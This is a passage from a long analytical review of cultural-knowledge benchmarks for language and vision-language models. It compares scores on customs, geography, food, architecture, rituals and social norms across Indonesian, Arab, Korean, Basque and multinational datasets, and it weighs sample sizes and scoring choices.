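| Daily activities | 76.1% | 93.1% | 79.4% | 90.2% |
| Agriculture | 72.7% | 93.8% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| Weddings | 66.9% | 82.5% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Children | 64.6% | 84.7% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| Traditional games | 64.6% | 78.6% | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| Death | 63.5% | 79.4% | 84.4% | 91.3% |
| Family relationships | 63.0% | 85.2% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

The first column nearly matches the common claim about customs. GPT-4 did best on art, which covers instruments, folk songs and dances, and worst on family relationships, death, children and games. One family item is about whether two co-workers in North Sumatra can marry if their mothers have the same surname. On items that aren't specific to a province, however, food was GPT-4's worst topic and family relationships ranked in the middle.

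The order of topics in Indonesia doesn't match the order in the Arab countries. The rank correlation between the two columns of place-specific items is 0.03, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Family relationships rank last in Indonesia and second in the Arab countries. Part of the mismatch is noise, since some topics have few place-specific items, and the two columns come from different models. Still, if some topics were inherently hard for language models, the two orders would probably be at least roughly similar.

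The low Arab score on children is an example of that noise. The published percentages imply that only 21 of the 117 parenting items are specific to a country. GPT-4o therefore got 16 of those 21 right, and two more correct answers would have raised its score to 86%.

Combining the two kinds of item gives a more reliable ranking of topics. GPT-4o does best on holiday activities (92.6%) and worst on daily activities (87.4%), a gap of only about 5 points. AceGPT-v2, a model adapted for Arabic, does best on idioms (84.7%) and worst on food (75.7%). Qwen2.5-72B does best on family relationships (87.3%) and worst on idioms (74.6%), with food just above idioms. A typical food item is about what Egyptians add to koshari at lunch (hot sauce and tomato sauce, not taro or peas).

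Sadallah and colleagues explain that country-specific items are harder because models more easily pick up knowledge that several countries share. Neither they nor Mahendra and colleagues explain the ranking of the topics. But the share of country-specific items varies from 13% for death to 69% for idioms, so models can score low on a topic simply because it has more of them.

Mahendra and colleagues also compared rules of behaviour with objects more directly. Two annotators labelled 200 random items by the kind of culture involved, and an item could have several labels:

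| Kind of culture | Share of items | Merak | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | 37.5% | 38.7% | 62.7% | 73.6% |
| Artifacts | 42.5% | 55.3% | 74.1% | 67.8% |
| Rituals | 30% | 53.3% | 65.0% | 70.7% |

Merak, a small Indonesian model, and Llama 3 did worse on norms than on artifacts, which fits the common claim. GPT-4 did better on norms than on any other kind of item. There are only about 75 items on norms, so each model's score on them has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and GPT-4's higher score on norms could be due to chance. Merak's 17-point deficit is less likely to be. Perhaps norms are hard mainly for weaker models, but three models are too few to tell.

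### Geography in Korean exams and Basque trivia

None of the benchmarks so far has a geography score. An early Korean one does. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *CLIcK*, collected 1,995 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,345 are about culture and the rest about language. Some come from official exams, and GPT-4 wrote the others from a textbook for immigrants. The two strongest models, tested in autumn 2023, found geography harder than almost anything else:

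| Category | Items | From exams | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 309 | 8% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| Politics | 84 | 6% | 47.8% | 60.9% |
| Pop culture | 41 | 63% | 68.6% | 59.6% |
| Law | 219 | 77% | 55.3% | 57.1% |
| Economy | 59 | 3% | 47.6% | 53.6% |
| Tradition | 222 | 27% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| Geography | 131 | 70% | 45.4% | 43.3% |
| History | 280 | 100% | 31.3% | 35.0% |

The gap between society and geography is 15 points for GPT-3.5 and 19 for Claude 2, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The gap may have more to do with the source of the questions than with their subject. Exam writers want to separate good candidates from weak ones, while GPT-4 only turned textbook chapters into questions. The two lowest-scoring categories rely heavily on exams. But law scores are fairly good even though 77% of the law questions come from exams, so the source can't be the whole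 explanation.

Kim and colleagues found no clear pattern by category when they looked at individual questions. For example, in the society category, one of the easiest, all 13 models could pick out which of four schemes is not a Korean housing policy, but none knew what a husband calls his wife's older brother (hyeongnim). Every Korean adult would be expected to know this custom.

The best comparison between geography and customs comes from the Basque Country. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024), in *BertaQA*, used 4,756 trivia questions with three options each, about half of them on Basque culture and half on the wider world. Both halves come from the same source and have the same eight categories, with about 300 questions per category in each half. If geography were easy by nature, it should do well in both. The figures below are for the English version, and the average covers 23 models:

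| Category | Average, local | Average, global | GPT-4 Turbo, local | GPT-4 Turbo, global | Claude 3 Opus, local | Claude 3 Opus, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society and traditions | 59.3% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 92.3% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Geography and history | 54.0% | 79.8% | 77.7% | 90.0% | 69.3% | 92.7% |
| Music and dance | 41.9% | 69.7% | 52.9% | 89.7% | 49.8% | 86.3% |

Models score higher on society and traditions than on geography and history in both the local and global halves, and the gap is larger on local questions. For Claude 3 Opus, the gap is 16 points on local questions, well above the margin of error of about 7, but the two categories are nearly equal on global questions. Of the 23 models, 21 did better on local society than on local geography. The exceptions are the two Llama 3 models, whose English scores by category are identical to their Basque ones, apparently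 because of a copying error.

These categories are only rough stand-ins for customs and geography. A sample question on society asks which of three organisations is part of the Basque Government, which is a fact about institutions. Geography and history includes questions about where the town of Atxondo is and which king of Navarre died in 882. Etxaniz and colleagues print examples of local questions that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the best models of the time, both got wrong. Of the first 25, seven are from geography and history, including four about places, and none are from society and traditions. One is a purely factual question about which of three towns does not border Elorrio.

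Models score lowest on music and dance in both halves. Many of the local questions in this category are about places, such as which of three Basque areas the dance called Dantzari comes from. Among the local categories, models score highest on science and technology, with an average of 60.6%. That category also includes questions about places, such as which town in Biscay is associated with dynamite.

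Etxaniz and colleagues attribute the low local scores to mostly English training data, and support this with an experiment on Latxa, a version of Llama 2 trained further on Basque text. That text came mostly from the web, and news was the largest part. On local questions in English, the largest Latxa scored 62.6%, against 49.2% for the original model. Its score rose 13.5 points on society and traditions but only 3.7 on geography and history. The two smaller models also gained more on society and traditions. Basque news probably mentions institutions and festivals far more often than which towns share a border, so a fact about a place can be as rare in text as a custom.

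### Differences between provinces

Scores usually vary more from place to place within a country or region than from topic to topic. On items that are each specific to one Indonesian province, GPT-4 scored 89.4% for Bali and 63.4% for East Java. That gap is 26 points, compared with 19.5 points between its best and worst topics. In the Arab world, GPT-4o got about 98% right for Jordan and 79% for Tunisia, a gap almost four times as wide as the gap between topics.

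Researchers usually explain such gaps by how much people write about a place. Mahendra and colleagues point out that Bali is a famous tourist destination and that West Java, the province with the second-best results, is next to Jakarta. Maji and colleagues found that models do well on Delhi and Maharashtra and badly on Bihar, Jharkhand and north-eastern states such as Sikkim and Tripura. They note that models tend to do better on states with world-famous cities. The explanation is incomplete, because GPT-4 does worst on East Java even though the province contains Surabaya, Indonesia's second-largest city.

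The idea that models score higher on better-documented regions fits Saudi Arabia less well. GPT-4 scored 66% on questions about the west and 36% on questions about the north, a gap Ayash and colleagues attribute to the pilgrims and visitors who come to Makkah and Medina. But FANAR and AceGPT did slightly better on the north than on the west, and Llama 3.3 did best on the south. If the west were simply better documented, all the models should benefit.

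A benchmark that uses one province to represent a country can be misleading. BLEnD's Indonesian regional data comes from West Java, where models do unusually well, so its scores probably overstate how well they know the rest of the country.

Telling the model which province a question is about also helps. GPT-4 got 69.1% of the IndoCulture items right with no location, 71.8% when told that the setting was Indonesia, and 75.9% when given the province. The questions in *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) describe an Indonesian province without naming it and then ask about something in its culture, so the model has to identify the place first. A wrong answer could come from either step, so these questions are less suitable for comparing knowledge of geography with knowledge of customs.

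### How often customs come last

| Benchmark | Scores used | Easiest | Hardest | Customs | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANSKRITI | 11 models | Religion, medicine, cultural common sense | Costume, cuisine, art | Among the easiest | No separate score |
| SaudiCulture | Five models | Crafts and work | Dating | Last, but probably not for GPT-4 | No separate score |
| ArabCulture | GPT-4o | Holiday activities | Daily activities | Spread over several topics | No separate score |
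| IndoCulture | GPT-4, province-specific items | Art | Family relationships | Last | No separate score |
| CLIcK | Claude 2 | Society | History | Mixed into society and tradition | Seventh of eight |
| BertaQA | Average, local questions | Science and technology | Music and dance | Second of eight, mixed with institutions | Fourth of eight, with history |

Models score lowest on customs in two of the six benchmarks, and both results depend on the model or on which items are counted. Geography is not the highest-scoring topic in any of them, but only two score it, and one of those combines it with history. The other lowest-scoring topics are history in Korea, music and dance in the Basque Country, daily activities in the Arab world, and costume, cuisine and art in India. Results for the arts are the least consistent of these, since the arts are also GPT-4's best topic in Indonesia.

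## Image benchmarks: food, buildings, clothing and rituals

Architecture is a small topic in text benchmarks such as SaudiCulture. A written question about a building has to name or describe it. Naming the building tends to turn the question into one about where it is or who built it, while describing it gives the model details it would otherwise have to recognize by sight. A photograph avoids both problems, so researchers mostly test architecture with pictures, as they often do with dishes, costumes and ceremonies. They test vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

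Answering a question about a picture usually requires recognising what is in it and knowing something about it. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CultureVLM*, had GPT-4o write separate questions for recognition and knowledge. For a photograph of Florence Cathedral, the recognition question is which of four Italian cathedrals it shows, and the knowledge question is which of four architects engineered the dome.

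Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the things in the pictures, knows the answer for a share *k* of those, and guesses blindly at the rest. Its score on the knowledge questions is then

score = *rk* + (1 − *rk*)/4

A model scores 67% whether it recognises 80% of the buildings and knows 70% of the facts about them, or recognises 70% and knows 80%, so the score alone doesn't show whether recognition or knowledge is weaker.

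Nine of the 16 models scored higher on knowledge than on recognition, which the formula implies should not happen. GPT-4o, for example, got 90.9% of the knowledge questions right and 84.7% of the recognition questions. Models can probably answer some of the knowledge questions without recognising the picture. For instance, Brunelleschi is a good guess for almost any question about an innovative dome.

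In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) review 35 papers on images and culture and argue that datasets often reduce culture to naming things. In one of their examples, an existing benchmark's questions about a photograph of a Filipino rice cake cover its name and when people sell it, but not who usually prepares it or whether it has religious significance. The same criticism applies to buildings, since a model can name a temple but be unable to describe what people do there.

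### Objects and rituals in GIMMICK

Tangible culture consists of things people can see or touch, such as dishes and buildings, and intangible culture consists of practices, rituals and beliefs. The main evidence that models know tangible culture better comes from *GIMMICK Globally Inclusive Multimodal Multitask Cultural Knowledge Benchmarking* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025). It covers 728 cultural items from 144 countries, all from UNESCO's records of intangible cultural heritage. Examples are perfume-making in Grasse and the Sidama new year festival in Ethiopia. The tangible things in GIMMICK are therefore mostly objects that people use in a listed practice, such as the metal straw for drinking tereré in Paraguay.

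The benchmark has six tasks. Models answer questions about photographs, answer questions about ten-second video clips, pick an item's country, pick its world region, name it and describe it. Only the photograph questions have published scores by facet. GPT-4o drafted about 17,000 of these questions from UNESCO's photographs and descriptions, and automatic filters and two rounds of checks by trained annotators reduced them to 2,233. For a photograph of a woman in a sash at the cherry festival in Sefrou, Morocco, the answer is her title, Cherry Queen. A reply counts as correct only if it begins with the expected words.

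Schneider and colleagues tested five closed models, which outsiders can use but not download (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 1.5), and 15 open ones. They published scores for the ten most common facets:

| Facet | Questions | Closed models, regions weighted equally | Closed models, questions weighted equally | Two largest open models, regions weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
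| Food | 96 | 30% | 27% | 29% |
| Instruments | 155 | 28% | 24% | 28% |
| Tools | 108 | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Craftsmanship | 177 | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Music | 210 | 16% | 16% | 19% |
| Art | 233 | 13% | 14% | 16% |
| Traditions | 390 | 14% | 14% | 15% |
| Festivals | 151 | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Dance | 150 | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Rituals | 241 | 8% | 7% | 9% |

The published averages give each of six world regions the same weight, which inflates the food score. The closed models got 68% on Latin American food, but that region has only six food questions. Weighting every question equally (the fourth column) lowers the food score to 27%, still nearly 20 points above rituals. That difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

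The broader claim about tangible and intangible culture has less support, because it depends mainly on food and instruments ranking highest and festivals, dance and rituals ranking lowest. In the middle of the table, art scores no higher than traditions and slightly lower than music. Clothing and architecture, two of the clearest kinds of tangible culture, have too few questions to be among the ten facets.

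Strict matching may also widen the gap. On a festival question, a model could identify the right festival but misspell a name such as Fichee-Chambalaalla. Schneider and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the replies with partial credit. The closed models averaged 47 points out of 100 on that measure, while the best of them got only 25% right under strict matching. The facet scores in the table use strict matching, so they may partly reflect how hard the answers are to spell.

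### Broad origin and detail

Models did far better when they only had to identify where something comes from. On average, the models picked the right country out of four 85% of the time and the right world region 81%. Corrected for guessing, the 85% score implies that they could identify the country about 80% of the time. Some of the tests also showed the items' titles, which often contain a place name and raised the scores somewhat, but with photographs alone the models still picked the right region 83% of the time.

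Models can place an item in the right region without knowing much about it. Given the title and photographs, they placed 90% of the items from sub-Saharan Africa in the right region, compared with 79% of those from Western Europe and North America. But on the detailed questions, the two largest open models got 9% right for sub-Saharan Africa and 24% for the West. Clothes, faces and landscape can probably reveal that a ceremony is African even when the model can't identify the ceremony.

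Training on images may make a model lose some detailed knowledge. Qwen2-VL 72B scored 40 out of 100 at describing items from Asia and the Pacific, while the text-only model that Schneider and colleagues paired with it scored 51. A vision-language model's low score on a facet therefore doesn't show that a text model from the same family knows equally little.

### Rituals ahead of food in CulturalVQA

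An earlier benchmark, CulturalVQA, gives nearly the opposite result. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) collected 2,378 short-answer questions about images from 11 countries, covering food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions. The closed models of the time, including GPT-4o, did better on rituals and traditions than on food, drink and clothing.

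GPT-4o scored about 63% on rituals, its best facet, and about 55% on clothing. Rituals have some 430 questions, and clothing, the smallest facet, has at most about 220. The margin of error on the difference is therefore at least 8 points, as large as the gap. Clothing's rank also varies between models. InternVL, the strongest open model in the study, did best on clothing, followed by traditions, rituals, food and drink. The closed models and InternVL all scored lower on food and drink than on rituals and traditions.

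The facets hide large differences between kinds of question. Awal and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the questions further, which gives these scores:

| Facet | What the question is about | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rituals | Celebrations | 86.8% | 64.2% |
| Traditions | Celebrations | 81.6% | 78.3% |
| Rituals | Locations and landmarks | 71.1% | 57.9% |
| Traditions | Locations and landmarks | 59.6% | 45.2% |
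| Rituals | Beliefs and customs | 58.9% | 39.7% |
| Traditions | Beliefs and customs | 57.1% | 35.9% |
| Food | Name or type | 63.1% | 41.9% |
| Food | Associated customs | 59.2% | 51.2% |
| Clothing | Name or type | 60.2% | 51.6% |
| Clothing | Associated customs | 40.0% | 57.7% |

Much of the models' success on rituals and traditions comes from questions about celebrations. One such question is which holiday season the objects in the picture are popular for, and the answer is Christmas. GPT-4o did slightly worse on beliefs and customs than on naming food, so CulturalVQA is poor evidence that models know customs better than dishes.

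Differences between countries are again much larger. GPT-4o got 76% right for Brazil and 43% for Nigeria, a range of 33 points.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The choice of models probably doesn't explain why the two studies differ on whether food or rituals came first. Both included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and within each study the order was the same for the strong open models as for the closed ones. The difference must come mostly from the questions and the scoring.

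The word "ritual" covers different things in CulturalVQA and GIMMICK. Sample questions in CulturalVQA's rituals facet are about the names of a Rwandan dance and an Indian floor drawing (rangoli), and the Turkish city that a group of performers comes from. In GIMMICK, dance and art are separate facets. CulturalVQA's food facet also includes customs. One question is about the event where people often eat a certain dish (Oktoberfest), and another is about when people put a certain food beside the bed (when they have flu). About 62% of the food questions are about something other than the food's name or type.

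These definitions can't explain the whole reversal. If GIMMICK's rituals, festivals, dance and art were a single facet, the closed models would score about 11% on it, still far below the 27% for food. Adding traditions would raise the score only to about 12%.

The source of the images probably matters more. Awal and colleagues took theirs from English-language web pages, and annotators could skip any that they didn't recognise or found irrelevant. Many of the celebrations on such pages are famous, whereas UNESCO's records contain many practices that few people outside one community have heard of. Rarer items should lower the scores on every facet, so this explains the reversal only if scores fall more for rituals and festivals than for food. That is plausible, because festivals vary widely in how well known they are, from Christmas to those held in a single village.

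Question wording and scoring also make GIMMICK harder than CulturalVQA for a model that doesn't know local names. GIMMICK's answers have to come from UNESCO's descriptions, which favours local terms, and a model's reply has to begin with the expected answer. CulturalVQA's annotators used English words for universal concepts, and GPT-4 judged whether a reply agreed with the locals' answers. A model that recognises a ceremony but doesn't know its local name can get credit on a CulturalVQA question about its purpose, but little on a GIMMICK question about its name.

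Awal and colleagues also checked whether some facets are harder for people. When locals' answers were compared with one another, scores ranged from 71% on rituals to 75% on drink, so disagreement among locals doesn't explain why the models score higher on some facets than others. The number of matching answers in a sample of InternVL's training data, where food was the most common facet, doesn't explain it either.

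Researchers could measure how much each difference contributes by asking models CulturalVQA's kinds of questions about UNESCO's festivals and scoring the answers to both sets with the same judge. Until then, the finding that models have "more knowledge of tangible culture" is established only for GIMMICK's items, questions and scoring.

### Scores for buildings and landmarks

Image benchmarks include many buildings, but few have a separate score for architecture. In GIMMICK, 52 of the 2,233 photograph questions, just over 2%, are about architecture. CulturalVQA's closest category is locations and landmarks, which appears under two facets. GPT-4o scored 60% on it in one facet and 71% in the other.

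The largest collection is CultureVerse, the dataset behind CultureVLM, whose test set has 31,382 multiple-choice questions on items from 188 countries and regions. Liu and colleagues sorted these items into 15 categories, two of which are famous landmarks and architectural styles. They then reported scores for three broad groups:

| Group | Categories | Average of 16 models | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
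|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature and local resources | Food, plants, animals, scenery, markets | 70.2% | 88.4% | 92.6% |
| Heritage and traditions | Festivals, clothing, handicrafts, music and dance, religion, performing arts | 69.3% | 86.5% | 91.5% |
| History and landmarks | Landmarks, architectural styles, historical artifacts, historical figures | 67.9% | 87.4% | 89.5% |

History and landmarks is the weakest group for 14 of the 16 models, though usually by a small margin. Liu and colleagues suggest that the internet has relatively little material on historical figures and landmarks, and that recognising a building requires having seen it from several sides. The second reason is plausible for buildings, but the group also includes portraits and museum pieces, so its score could be low because historical figures are hard, even if landmarks are easy. Some buildings may also fall outside the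 group, because temples and churches are the examples given for the religion category.

*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) has about 10,000 questions in ten categories, covering 30 countries and 31 languages. Yadav and colleagues point out that the categories are slightly modified from a scheme for general picture questions, not one designed for culture. The survey *When Continue Learning Meets Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) reports that models did best on the category about people and less well on food and pop culture when the prompts were in local languages.

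K-Viscuit, a Korean benchmark from *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* (2024), includes architecture among its subjects and uses photographs from Wikimedia Commons. It has 657 questions, and native speakers checked the questions and answers. Even if a quarter of the questions were about architecture, the score of a model that got half of those right would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so K-Viscuit could reveal only large differences between a model's scores on architecture and food.

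The language of the question also complicates ALM-bench results. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) reports results for 39 of the benchmark's languages. CulturalPangea, a version of the Pangea model with extra training on cultural knowledge, scored 75.9% in English and 31.3% in Amharic. If questions about Ethiopian churches were in Amharic and questions about English cathedrals were in English, most of the difference in scores could come from the language rather than the buildings.

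### Whether a landmark tests architecture, geography or fame

Questions about the same photograph of a famous building can test different things. Asking for the building's name tests recognition, asking for its city tests geography, and asking who commissioned it tests history. A question about architecture would be about the building itself, such as its materials, how the roof stays up, or how its layout suits the way people use it.

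Liu and colleagues print all three of their questions for each of two landmarks. The questions on Florence Cathedral cover its name, the engineer of its dome and a legend about a stone head. Those on Pha That Luang, a Buddhist monument in Laos, cover its name, the king who had it rebuilt and what happens at its festival. None of the six is about either building's form or construction. Answering them all correctly would show that a model knows a good deal about the two landmarks, but would be little evidence that it knows how people in Italy or Laos build.

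Fame comes in when researchers choose the buildings. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to extract only the most famous cultural elements from Wikipedia. They dropped anything that appeared only once in a country's documents, and chose the more common items for the test set. This makes sense for a test of well-known culture. It also means that the landmarks are the buildings that models are most likely to have seen with a caption. A farmhouse or an ordinary block of flats would be a better test of architecture, because a model can't simply recall its name. (How fame and frequency in text affect scores in general is a separate question, which text benchmarks are better suited to answer.)

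Scores of this kind can change quickly with further training. LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small open model, got 51% of the recognition questions right. After training on CultureVerse, which included other photographs of the same kinds of items, it got 88%. Liu and colleagues also trained a copy only on food, plants, animals, scenery and markets. This copy got 69% of the recognition questions on history and landmarks right, compared with 87% for a copy trained on history and landmarks. If the untrained model was about as good at these questions as at the rest, roughly half of the improvement on them came without training on history and landmarks. That half more likely came from practice with the question format than from better knowledge of buildings.

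GPT-4o's high scores also call for some caution, because the model helped choose the items and wrote many of the questions. People later checked the test set for errors, but that wouldn't have removed any advantage GPT-4o gained from familiar wording.

### Dishes in mixed scenes

A landmark can also affect the answer when the question isn't about a building. In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) put dishes from one culture next to food or places from another. They started with photographs of 247 dishes from 30 countries, plus 50 street scenes and landmarks from five continents. They used image generators to combine these into about 23,000 pictures, which people then checked.

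Each dish appeared alone, beside another dish, in front of a background, and with both. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to name the dish and the country most closely associated with it. Accuracy was 1 to 8 points lower for the name and 1 to 14 points lower for the country than when the dish appeared alone. Backgrounds reduced accuracy far more than a second dish did, and streets reduced it about as much as landmarks.

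Wrong answers tended to match the added dish or background. Averaged over the models, 15% of answers switched to its country, and another 12% switched to a different country on the same continent. Accuracy was highest when the dish and its surroundings came from the same country and lowest when they came from different continents.

To check whether any added object would confuse a model, Kim and colleagues repeated the test with an apple, a car, scissors and a teddy bear. Cultural material generally hurt Gemini's performance at least as much as these objects did, and backgrounds had the strongest effect. The researchers also collected 100 real photographs of meals. Models did best when both dishes in a photograph came from the same culture, worse when shown only one dish cropped from it, and worst when the dishes came from different cultures. This makes it less likely that the effect comes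 only from using artificial images.

A model that doesn't recognise a stew can reasonably guess Ethiopia if the background is a street in Addis Ababa, as a person might. In these pictures, though, the researchers chose the backgrounds independently of the dish, and the models often changed answers they had got right without the background. Models that were less sure of a dish on its own generally changed their answers more, but some answers changed even when the model had been confident. So the problem is partly weak knowledge of the dish and partly giving the surroundings too much weight.

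Simple remedies had little effect. Telling Ovis2.5-9B to concentrate on the dish raised its accuracy on dishes with backgrounds from 5.7% to 6.0%, and further training on mixed pictures raised it to 8.6%. Asking models to reason step by step sometimes made them rely on the background more. Liu and colleagues also found that step-by-step descriptions usually made recognition worse, often because models described details that weren't there.

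In most image benchmarks, the surroundings match the subject and so help the model. They probably help more with some subjects than with others. A photograph of a festival often shows the street, the crowd and their clothes, while a photograph of a dish may show little more than a plate. This could partly explain why models score higher on rituals and traditions than on food in CulturalVQA. Researchers could test this by cropping out the surroundings and asking the same questions again.

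## Tests of social norms and comparisons with surveys of people

To test customs directly, researchers describe an act and have a model judge whether people in a given place would accept it. None of the five main studies of this kind covers factual geography, so they can't settle whether models do worse on customs than on geography. But they help separate three reasons for a wrong answer about a custom. The model may lack information about the custom, may have the information but fail to use it, or may have learned what people accept in general but not in that country.

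Three of the five benchmarks take their norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website that explains other countries' manners to outsiders. The site describes each custom clearly in English, and models may have seen those descriptions in training. Scores on these three may therefore overstate how well models know customs that nobody has written up.

### Telling the model the norm

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The model judges whether the behaviour in each story is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The task has three versions. The first gives only the country, the second gives a general value behind the norm, and the third states the norm itself.

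The models tested are now obsolete, but the comparison between versions of the test is still useful. When given the norm, the best model scored just under 82%, and people scored more than 95%. When given only the country or the value, models scored below 60%, while people still scored above 90%.

The best models therefore got roughly 40 answers in 100 wrong without the norm and 18 with it. Those 18 can't come from not knowing the norm, because the model had it in front of it. The other 22 or so are harder to interpret. Stating the norm supplies knowledge, but it also shows the model which detail of the story matters. A model may know a dozen rules about visiting a home in Egypt and still not notice which of them the story turns on. (Researchers have since tried supplying such norms through web search.)

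Models also identified acceptable behaviour more accurately than unacceptable behaviour. A model that tends to label any behaviour acceptable would show the same pattern, even with little knowledge of any country.

### Three norms at once

*CultureForest* (2026) has 5,378 items from 53 countries and regions, and each item involves three norms. In one item, a young Afghan man meets a female cousin at a family party in Kabul. Its norms cover using the right hand, touching people of the opposite sex, and winking. Three of the four greetings he might choose break one norm each, and the fourth breaks none.

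Models get the same items in three formats. In the first, they choose the best of the four acts. In the second, they judge each act separately and get credit only if all four judgements are right. In the third, they write their own answer, and a small verifier model classifies it as following, breaking or not addressing each norm.

| Model | Choosing one of four | Judging all four separately | Written answer (−100 to 100) |
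|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 50.6% | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 52.2% | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 53.3% | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 31.4% | 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.3% | 3.5% | 35.0 |

The scoring rule explains much of the large drop from the first column to the second. If a model judges single acts correctly 84% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right only 50% of the time (0.84⁴). The multiple-choice version may also be too easy. In the Afghan item, the correct option is that the man acts "to ensure his gesture is consistent with cultural expectations", so a model can pick it without knowing anything about Afghanistan.

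The written answers rarely break a norm. According to the verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 70% of the norms that people should never violate, broke 0.4% and didn't address 29%. An unaddressed norm loses half as many points as a broken one, and unaddressed norms account for most of the points the leading models lose. *CultureForest* attributes the gaps to caution, but some may be omissions that no local person would mind. For example, if a model's answer is that the man should put his hand on his heart and smile, the verifier may count the norm about winking as unaddressed. The verifier also makes mistakes. Its labels matched human labels on 81 to 86% of answers from models it was not trained on.

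All eight domains in the benchmark are about customs or close to them, which should make it a good place to compare one kind of custom with another. However, *CultureForest* doesn't report accuracy by domain. It reports how far models agree on which countries are hard, measured by the average rank correlation between their orderings of the countries:

| Domain | Items | Agreement, separate judgements | Agreement, written answers |
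|---|---|---|---|
| Etiquette | 1,262 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Dates of significance | 1,223 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Business culture | 959 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Communication | 685 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Greetings | 640 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Naming | 412 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Religion | 131 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Family | 66 | 0.33 | 0.96 |

High agreement on etiquette means that models find the same countries hard, which can happen whether their scores are high or low. *CultureForest* suggests that models disagree more about family, religion and holidays because these topics are more deeply cultural. For family and religion, a simpler explanation is that there are few items. With 66 family items for 53 countries and regions, a country's rank may depend on one or two questions. The number of items doesn't explain the low agreement on holidays, which have more than a thousand.

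Differences between countries are large here too. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges acts separately, its scores for its best and worst countries are 41 points apart. Many countries have only 50 to 100 items, so a spread of about 25 points would be expected by chance alone.

### Knowing a norm and using it

*CultureForest* also tests whether models know the norms behind the items. A model counts as knowing a norm if it calls the norm true and a reworded, contradictory version false. Models did better on items where they knew at least two of the three norms, but GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy of the leading models despite knowing the fewest norms. Knowing the norms made almost no difference in the two smallest Qwen3.5 models and helped only in those with at least 4 billion parameters.

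Models plausibly have trouble using their knowledge, but this comparison exaggerates the problem. It counts a model as having the knowledge even if the model knows only two of the three norms, yet the third norm makes one of the four acts wrong. If the model approves that act, its mistake is about a norm it doesn't know.

Giving models all three norms is a cleaner test, and it improved their scores. The leading models all improved by a similar amount, and their ranking stayed roughly the same. If missing knowledge were the main difference between them, the models that knew fewer norms should have gained more.

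Models can also answer correctly without knowing the relevant norm. In an item about Nepal, a foreign businessman asks for a lower price after a senior manager has confirmed the deal. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected this as bad faith and a threat to the manager's standing. Its reasoning relied mostly on business manners that apply almost anywhere, so such items are a poor test of whether a model knows Nepali norms.

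### Knowing a custom and responding respectfully

*AdaCultureSafe* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know customs and whether they speak about them with respect. It collects about 4,800 descriptions of customs in 22 countries and pairs each with about five multiple-choice questions and five hostile requests. For the Chinese idea of "face", one question is what the concept represents, and one request is to explain why the Chinese "obsession" with face is a barrier to honest communication and should be abandoned. Two judge models score how respectful the reply is.

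| Model | Knowledge | Respect (out of 100) | Correlation across customs | Correlation across countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 55.6 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.7% | 54.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 59.9 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The fourth column shows the main finding of Kang and colleagues, that whether a model knows a custom barely predicts how respectfully it responds to an attack on that custom. Models replied no more respectfully about customs on which they got more than 80% of the questions right than about customs on which they got less than 20% right.

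This weak correlation may be partly due to how knowledge was measured. The models got more than 60% of the questions right for over 90% of the customs, and each custom had only five questions, so the scores move in steps of 20 points. Scores that are this coarse and nearly all high have little variation to correlate with anything else.

The last column, however, calculated from the published country averages, shows that two of the three models score higher on respect for countries where they score higher on knowledge of customs. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, gets 94% on knowledge and 73 on respect for the United States, and 88% and 50 for Saudi Arabia. With 22 countries, a correlation of 0.60 is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that knowledge produces respect. Both could come from training on more, and more favourable, text about a country. The judges may also be more tolerant of criticism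 aimed at Americans.

In two further experiments, Kang and colleagues changed knowledge and respect separately. Putting false information about a custom in the prompt sharply reduced the number of correct answers but didn't make replies less respectful. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer replies that defend a custom with relevant facts raised its respect score by 12 points and left its knowledge almost unchanged.

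The model seems mostly to have learned a general habit of defending customs against criticism, though the paper interprets the training result as better use of cultural knowledge. All the training examples were about China, but the gain there (12.6 points) was smaller than in Japan or South Korea (14.7 each), and Ethiopia still gained 11.7 points.

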